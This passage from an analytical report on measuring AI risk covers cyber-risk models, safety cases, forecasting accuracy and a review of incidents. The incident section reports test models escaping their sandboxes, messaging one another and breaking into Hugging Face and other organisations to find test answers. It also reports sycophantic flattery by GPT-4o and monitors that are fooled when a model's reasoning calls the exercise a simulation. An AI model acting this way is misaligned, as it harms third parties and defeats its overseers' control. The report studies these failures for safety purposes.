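Some of the model's assumptions make the risk look larger, for instance that attackers can get around the AI's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their methods in response. Others make it look smaller, since the nine scenarios leave out many existing attacks and any not yet invented. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, which seems right because the choice of experts alone can change the estimate by a factor of ten.

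### How errors multiply

Even good estimates of each step can give a very uncertain total. The extra $20 million in the earlier example comes from multiplying 1,000 attempts, a rise of one percentage point in the success rate, and $2 million per success. Suppose each number has a 95% range from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, and the errors are independent and roughly normal on a log scale. The 95% range for the total is then about $3 million to $130 million.

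Independent errors combine on that scale as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√[(log 3)² + (log 3)² + (log 3)²] = √3 × log 3.

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 6.7 (3^√3) in either direction, so the extra loss could plausibly range from $3 million to $134 million.

The factor is 6.7 rather than 27 (3 × 3 × 3) because independent errors partly cancel. If one mistake pushed all three estimates in the same direction, the range would be about $0.7 million to $540 million.

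Errors of this kind are likely with AI, because a model that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others. Yet according to Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, most current risk models assume that their factors are independent. Modeling the dependencies is a lot of work, because any two factors might be related, and five factors form 10 pairs while ten form 45. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by tying the stages of an attack to the same benchmarks and by sampling one expert at a time.

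Adding detail to a risk model can make its estimate more uncertain. If ten independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 3, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 32. Dividing a step into smaller ones helps only if people can estimate the smaller steps more accurately. Participants in the workshop doubted that present data usually make this possible, and warned that a very detailed model may give "a false sense of accuracy".

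### Dividing up an allowance for risk

Developers can also start by setting the largest total risk they will accept, then divide it among the possible causes. They may do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of its software. The safety case's main claim is that the agent has a less than 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million.

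| Cause of harm | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Barrett and colleagues first divided the total equally between harms with and without human malice. They then divided the 1 in 20,000 for harms without malice between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues a goal the company does not want. Adding the chances is sound even if the causes are related, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

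The last division, of the allowance for scheming, is unfinished. A scheming agent could sabotage the robots' software or attack the company's own computer systems, but the draft assigns the whole allowance, 1 in 40,000, to sabotage of the software, leaving nothing for attacks on the company.

Setting an allowance does not show that anyone can meet it. If *n* trials pass without a failure, the upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/*n*. By this rule, RobotCorp would need 120,000 three-month periods without harm to show from experience alone that it meets its allowance, which would take one company 30,000 years.

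Testing each defence separately is more practical. Suppose code reviewers miss one act of sabotage in 200, and physical limits on the robot, such as a maximum force, fail to contain one in 200. If these failures are independent, one act in 40,000 will get past both defences. A company could manage about 600 tests of each defence, and if there were no failures, the results would support both 1 in 200 figures. But an agent that tried ten times in three months would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding.

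The assumption of independence is much harder to test. If one act in 1,000 can defeat both defences for the same reason, the risk from a single attempt is 40 times the allowance. The whole argument might also contain a mistake, and as Ord and colleagues' formula shows, even a small chance of that can outweigh a risk of 1 in 40,000.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They list among the weaknesses that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 target or assessed how confident anyone should be in it, and they mark most of the evidence "to be gathered". Their imaginary chief executive is deciding only whether to pay for more safety work, and the draft is useful for that because it identifies which tests to run. But reading "below 1 in 40,000" in such a document as a measurement would be a serious mistake.

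The exercise also revealed a practical reason for developers to disclose more to their customers. RobotCorp tried to build on a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for the same model, but it covered use inside Google, where the company's own staff and software oversee the model, and addressed severe harm, which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers tell customers under what conditions their safety claims hold and how their models tend to fail, as makers of other safety-critical parts do.

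### Estimating losses from events that have not happened

The cyber model could start from records of past crime, but no such records exist for unprecedented catastrophes. So *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, pairs a team of scenario writers with a team of insurance underwriters.

Each round of writing adds catastrophes for the underwriters to work on. The total loss over a period *t* is

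X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If underwriters expect a scenario once in 200 years on average, with an average loss of $10 billion, it adds $50 million to the expected loss each year. An estimate based only on past events would add nothing for it.

Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical analysis supports keeping the two teams independent. This is sensible, because someone who has spent weeks making a catastrophe vivid may come to overestimate its probability. The analysis also supports writing scenarios with plenty of detail about what could cause the harm and what might prevent it. This detail gives the underwriters separate steps to estimate, and it can reduce exaggerated fears by showing how many things would have to go wrong together.

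The underwriters would still have no insurance claims to learn from, so their figures would be judgements much like those in the cyber model. The total would also rise with each scenario the writers added, even if the world had become no more dangerous, and two versions of the same catastrophe might both count towards it.

The total could also be too low. Workshop participants said that many risk models give only a lower bound, because they cover a fraction of the ways things could go wrong. A lower bound can be enough to show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

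### Whether rough numbers help

A very uncertain estimate can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and would halve the estimated $20 million of extra losses from AI-assisted attacks. Even if the true extra loss is only $3 million, the bottom of the range, the safeguard saves $1.5 million and is worth buying. If it costs $10 million, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether it is worth buying, because the savings could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $67 million.

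A risk model's comparisons between safeguards are often more reliable than its estimates of total harm. A safeguard that halves the success rate of attempts prevents more harm than one that cuts it by a tenth, whether there are 1,000 attempts a year or 3,000. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may produce quite different estimates of annual damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

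Numbers also make disagreements easier to find. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may mean very different things. If one expects 15 criminal groups and the other expects 60, they know what they disagree about and can look for evidence on it. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their figures despite the uncertainty.

The case against these models is that multiplying guesses together makes the result look more reliable than it is. Someone who reads that AI will add $20 million a year to the cost of cybercrime may not learn that the figure depends on nine people's judgments about what a hacking puzzle implies about criminals. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse a model's conclusions, and for catastrophes there are no outcomes to check them against. The baseline will also get harder to estimate, because once most criminals use AI, nobody will be able to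 observe how much damage they would do without it.

These criticisms matter most when a regulator uses a model to decide whether a system is below a legal limit. If the limit were $50 million a year, a system with an estimate of $20 million would pass, even though the plausible range extends to $134 million. The regulator could require the top of the range to be below the limit, but developers would then have a reason to report narrow ranges. A rough model is probably better than none for choosing between precautions, because people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide how much to spend on reducing it.

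Developers can make the guesswork visible by publishing the inputs along with the result. Murray and colleagues did this for the ransomware scenario, giving a source or a reason for each estimate. A reader who thinks there are 100 attempts a year rather than 200 can change that input, which lowers the expected loss without AI from $102 million to $51 million.

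## Forecasts of AI harms and how accurate they have been

The experts in the cyber risk model judged one step of an attack at a time. Forecasters can also directly estimate the probability of a whole event, such as an AI disaster before 2050. Few of the harms they forecast have had time to happen, so most of the evidence on their accuracy comes from related questions, such as how fast AI would improve.

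### Scoring a forecast

Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to take an umbrella. Scoring rules therefore also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score, which OpenAI's researchers used for their simulation, is −log of the probability given to whatever happened. For both, lower is better.

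In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three years earlier, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The corresponding log scores, using natural logs, are 3.8, 2.5 and 0.7. The Brier score cannot go above 1, but the log score has no upper limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

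### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less, and another quarter gave 12% or more. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites these figures and adds that months of argument changed few minds. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical. The concerned group put the chance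 of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that the participants had underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI ability, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

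Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical participant was no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, just as OpenAI's simulation for GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the old model's rates. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which favours a rule that predicts no change. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

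Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk, so the results give little reason to favor either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that if such an event happened, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035, which implies a probability of roughly 31% by then.

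The panel also considered a much larger catastrophe, in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030:

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
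| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The panel has tended to underestimate this speed. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader replied that this was only 5 of 15 problems.

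In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. It measured a task's length by the time a human expert would need. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Estimates of harm also vary with the panel and the question. Experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated 18 AI risks at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The institute's experts gave a lower chance, 62% over 24 years, to an event that might kill only 50 people. The assumption of no further precautions probably explains part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, which a few very high answers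 can raise a lot, while the institute reported medians.

### Predictions of how much AI would help novices in biology

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

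The higher figure is based on the assumption that a model that does well on such tests would help people in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that assumption by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading language models. Only 5 of the 76 people in the internet group and 4 of the 77 in the language-model group completed all three core tasks.

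Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them:

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
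| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the language-model group would have succeeded instead of 4. The superforecasters came closest, although with groups this small their lead could be luck.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but it is less clear that they overestimated how much AI would help. Their median forecasts imply that language models would raise the success rate by a factor of about 2.25. So few people finished that the trial's 95% interval for this factor runs from 0.24 to 2.62. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, their best estimate was 1.4, and the upper limit was again 2.62. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling of the success rate.

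After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without. A regulator can learn from this which evidence would change informed people's minds, but the trial could not test whether the 0.3% estimate was accurate.

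Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and, in this one case, overestimated what people could do with its help. This matters for risk models like the one for cybercrime, which rely on experts to estimate harm from test scores.

### Predictions of faster research at Anthropic

The institute's experts associate faster AI progress with more risk, although AI that speeds up AI research is not itself a harm. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

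The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared METR's estimate with earlier predictions. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before the report, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These predictions look low, but the comparison is rough. The top of Greenblatt's range equals the bottom of METR's, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may have sped up more than research as a whole.

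Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, partly because the details might help others go faster, according to a public statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted by KSL, a Utah news outlet. Asking staff is a poor substitute, and earlier in the year METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey about the effects of AI, because previous research had shown that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

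### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026, and −0.26 in summer 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) could not distinguish the summer gap from chance.

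These tournaments ask questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Bots could cheaply make thousands of similar forecasts about AI, such as how many incidents a database will record next month, and people could score them soon afterward. When forecasting a catastrophe by 2100, bots have no more outcomes to learn from than people do.

### Why small probabilities are hard to check

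Suppose Ana puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 a year, Ben puts it at 1 in 1,000, and ten years pass without one. If Ana is right, the chance of ten quiet years was 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. If Ben is right, it was 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%. The evidence favours Ben by the ratio of these numbers:

0.990 / 0.904 ≈ 1.09.

Someone who had thought Ana and Ben equally likely to be right would now give Ben about a 52% chance. It would take about 330 years without a disaster for the evidence to favour Ben by 20 to 1. A single disaster would favour Ana by 10 to 1, but by then the warning would be too late.

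Checking many small probabilities at once is much easier than checking one. If Ana gives 330 unrelated harms a 1 in 100 chance each this year and none of them happens, that one year provides the same 20 to 1 evidence. This works only if the harms are unrelated. If all 330 depend on the same safeguard, a year without harm may show only that the safeguard held.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more pessimistic. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same figures except that they never go below 1%. They calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first forecaster would get the better log score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

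Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, since the cautious forecaster would expect at least ten of the events to happen and only about five would. Exaggerated estimates of small risks can therefore be detected when there are many comparable events, which is not the case for human extinction.

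### Whether forecasts of extinction should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. Car insurers have past cases. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction by AI have neither relevant past cases nor a reliable theory. Past extinctions of animals, for instance, are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny number, but that it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about.

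A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction. Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, and his co-authors had already described tournaments as badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

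Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and the log score's penalty for near-zero forecasts encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. They conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing model weights, because the people they burden are owed a better explanation. They do support using forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

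One reply, similar to the Bayesian reply to Knight, is that a minister who rejects restrictions because extinction is "very unlikely" is also making a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. A reader of their essay answered that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also help if it is high.

This reply seems right about the evidence, since a lack of evidence undermines a confident low estimate as much as a confident high one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and someone could accept everything they say about forecasting but still support restrictions because the burden should fall on the companies creating the risk.

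Another reply is that forecasts can be useful even if the probabilities are guesses. The middle half of the biology forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, but the forecasters could still say how a new trial result would change their minds. Some long-range forecasts also eventually get scored. *Long range subjective probability* uses predictions from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear powers, and the last of these predictions came due in 2022.

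The objection is strong against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement of extinction risk, but much weaker against the panel's other forecasts. When the FBI publishes its figure for cybercrime losses in 2031, people can compare it with the $46 billion and $70 billion that the experts predicted.

### Estimates by company staff

Some employees of AI companies give their own probabilities in public. The Business Times' *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The article cites no probability from Anthropic itself, though it says the company's investor prospectus warns of existential risks.

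Hubinger's 10% figure is a statement of personal belief. It shows that at least one person who studies these systems closely is seriously worried, and that working at Anthropic has not reassured him, but not that Anthropic has measured the risk or that its staff typically agree. People who fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and those who make alarming estimates are more likely to appear in the news. The article also doesn't make clear what event the figure refers to. Cars with automated driving systems have already been involved in deaths, so Hubinger presumably meant something far larger, but a reader can't tell whether he meant a million deaths or human extinction.

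Insiders have information that outsiders lack. Mowshowitz points out that laboratory staff had warned of rapid acceleration before METR examined Anthropic's data, and METR's findings largely matched their warnings. That is a good reason to listen to staff about how quickly research is moving, which they can observe at work. It is a weaker reason to trust their estimates of extinction risk, because in the 2022 tournament forecasters' accuracy about the near future was not correlated with their views on long-run risk.

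Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show whether a forecast of 1% for the decade was better than one of 10%, because that outcome is only 1.1 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Hubinger's reasons would be more useful to a reader than the number, because other people could start checking them now.

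## What the record of deployed systems shows

Nobody can yet score a forecast of catastrophe, but AI has already had smaller side effects, and people can check who expected them. This section compares five well-documented cases by whether anyone named the harm beforehand or estimated how likely it was, what tests showed, how the harm came to light, and how long that took. Two happened while companies were testing their models, but the models attacked real organisations.

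### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT replied with slogans praising hunger.

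OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a fairly candid account of the failure. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and this failure didn't involve any.

The tests that OpenAI did run gave good results. In a small trial, users liked the new version, which is unsurprising because people tend to like flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the quantitative results over their impressions.

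The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for the kind of reply users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Perrow thought designers would miss this kind of interaction.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI could see the problem in users' feedback and its own monitoring, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That is a rough ceiling on how many people the update could have reached, not a count of those who received a harmful reply or acted on one.

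### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI had warned of a related harm in its *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024, saying that people might form social relationships with the model and need other people less. Some early testers had written messages to it such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI gave no probability and promised further study. When it released the sycophantic update eight months later, its release tests still did not include its research on emotional reliance.

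In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance, along with psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, to its standard tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of each problem. The last column below is based on 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

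| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. They also don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they count people in apparent distress, many of whom would have been in distress without it. There is little evidence on the harm itself. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

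The figures are uncertain even as a measure of distress, because a detector of rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The estimate will be 0.16%, more than double the true share of 0.07%.

The weekly figures are also hard to convert into annual ones. A weekly share of 0.15% could mean anything from 0.15% to 7.8% of users in a year, depending on whether the same people show signs every week or different people do.

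OpenAI estimated that its newer model reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the original rate. A fall from 10% to 3.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.35% are both 65% reductions, but at ChatGPT's scale the difference between them is a very large number of conversations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with its usual safeguards reduced. The models were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online anyway, left messages for one another and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mostly to look for answers to the test.

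People had foreseen something like this attack. In April, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that a model had escaped its test environment and reached the internet, although the testers had told it to try. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. METR expected these to become considerably harder to stop in the following months. This was a good warning, but the attack does not quite fit METR's description because OpenAI had started the test runs itself. METR also did not give a numerical probability.

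In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the unauthorised message board and the internet. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July but did not then know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI did not investigate until a security alert prompted it to on 19 July, about seven weeks after its staff had seen the first signs.

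One clue was already in OpenAI's test results, where 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could not solve a task honestly kept trying other methods, some of them increasingly risky.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate probably makes the monitors look better than they are, because OpenAI improved them during the investigation using what it had learned about the attack.

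The outside evidence is limited too. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs in May and the alert on 19 July.

The attack is also a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves with customers. OpenAI later found in a test that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems.

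### What Anthropic found in its old records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within a day or so the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, the model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open, and the model broke into a real organisation's systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins.

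Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) as though all 141,006 runs had open access, but the figure counts runs in which access was possible. Mowshowitz's main criticism is still fair, because Anthropic noticed nothing until a competitor's accident prompted it to check.

The first search also missed an incident. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

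Anthropic had already reported milder versions of the behaviour, in which a model took reckless steps to finish a task or explained away evidence that it should stop. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic had graded the likelihood of its models tampering with an organisation's systems as "very low", and raised the grade to "low" after the incidents.

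Anthropic's tests had given a faint warning about Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident. The company had trained two versions, one without some exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found the model much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. As with GPT-4o, the developer gave more weight to people liking the model than to a weak warning.

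After the incidents, Anthropic simulated a similar situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. A failure that common would have been easy to measure beforehand, but nobody had thought to test a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real.

Monitoring might not have helped. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, when run on the records, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning described the exercise as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's confidence in monitors that read a model's reasoning may therefore not be warranted in the next incident.

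### Dearer phones

No test of a model could have revealed that AI would make phones more expensive, even for people who have never used a chatbot. Phone prices have risen because AI data centres compete with phones and laptops for memory chips, which have become scarce.

Analysts who follow the chip industry were publicly warning of the component shortage by the end of 2025. They could do so because they watched orders and factory plans, which AI researchers writing lists of harms have little reason to read. The MIT repository's 24 kinds of risk include environmental damage but not component shortages. No single release caused the shortage, so it would have been odd for a developer to mention it in a system card.

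### How much people had foreseen

| Case | How far people foresaw it | Earlier estimate of likelihood | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in distress | Foreseen and measured, but only after release | None | 14 months from the warning about emotional reliance to a published figure |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | In kind but not in form | None | Two days after full release |
| Attack on Hugging Face | In kind but not in form | A judgement without a number | About seven weeks after the first signs |
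| Break-ins by Claude models | In kind but not in form | "Very low" | Three to seven months |
| Memory shortage | In kind, by market analysts | Analysts' price forecasts | Visible as prices rose |

Sycophancy is a borderline case because OpenAI's staff had already named this behaviour. It belongs with the others because nobody expected a minor update to cause it when each part of the update had looked beneficial.

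None of the five was wholly unforeseen. Calculator hacking, which OpenAI found in GPT-5.1, comes closer, but even that is an example of a model learning a shortcut to a reward, a problem researchers had known about for years. Any outcome can count as foreseen if the category is broad enough. According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site summarising a Reuters report, Anthropic has warned investors that its models may gain abilities that developers do not notice until launch. Almost any future surprise would fit that description, but the warning would not have helped anyone prevent it.

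Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told a particular outcome rated it as more likely than those who were told none, and they were largely unaware that being told had affected their judgment.

Testers' unease about an update may be much weaker evidence than it seems in hindsight, now that those who felt GPT-4o was slightly off seem obviously right. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 90% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. Of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 45 bad ones and 380 good ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have only about an 11% chance of being bad. That might still justify a delay of a few days. To know how reliable such warnings are,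 OpenAI would have to record the false alarms too.

The choice of cases also distorts the tally. When a test catches a problem and the developer fixes it before release, no incident occurs, so any collection of incidents will make tests look worse than they are. Unnoticed harms are missing too, and they are probably the ones people were least able to foresee. Four of the five cases come from two companies that investigated themselves and published the results. Anthropic's total went from none to three to four because it searched its records, and a company that never searched would still report none.

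Even published accounts can change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after more analysis, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned and that it had relied too much on their stated beliefs. Someone classifying the case in July would have recorded a different kind of harm than someone classifying it in September.

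### Why incident counts are not rates

Several organisations try to keep a wider record. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to collect news stories and sort them into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it could happen.

An entry may be only loosely connected to any harm. One of the monitor's entries, OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, covers Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models. The monitor labels it a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation that no harm has occurred yet. That may be true of the unreleased model in the headline, but the summary also mentions Anthropic's recent "internal cyber incidents", in which Claude models broke into real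 organisations.

The entry is still useful to someone looking for news about AI risk, but it shouldn't be counted as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful. A company can add to the total in this way by publishing a frank risk report, and would add nothing if it stayed silent.

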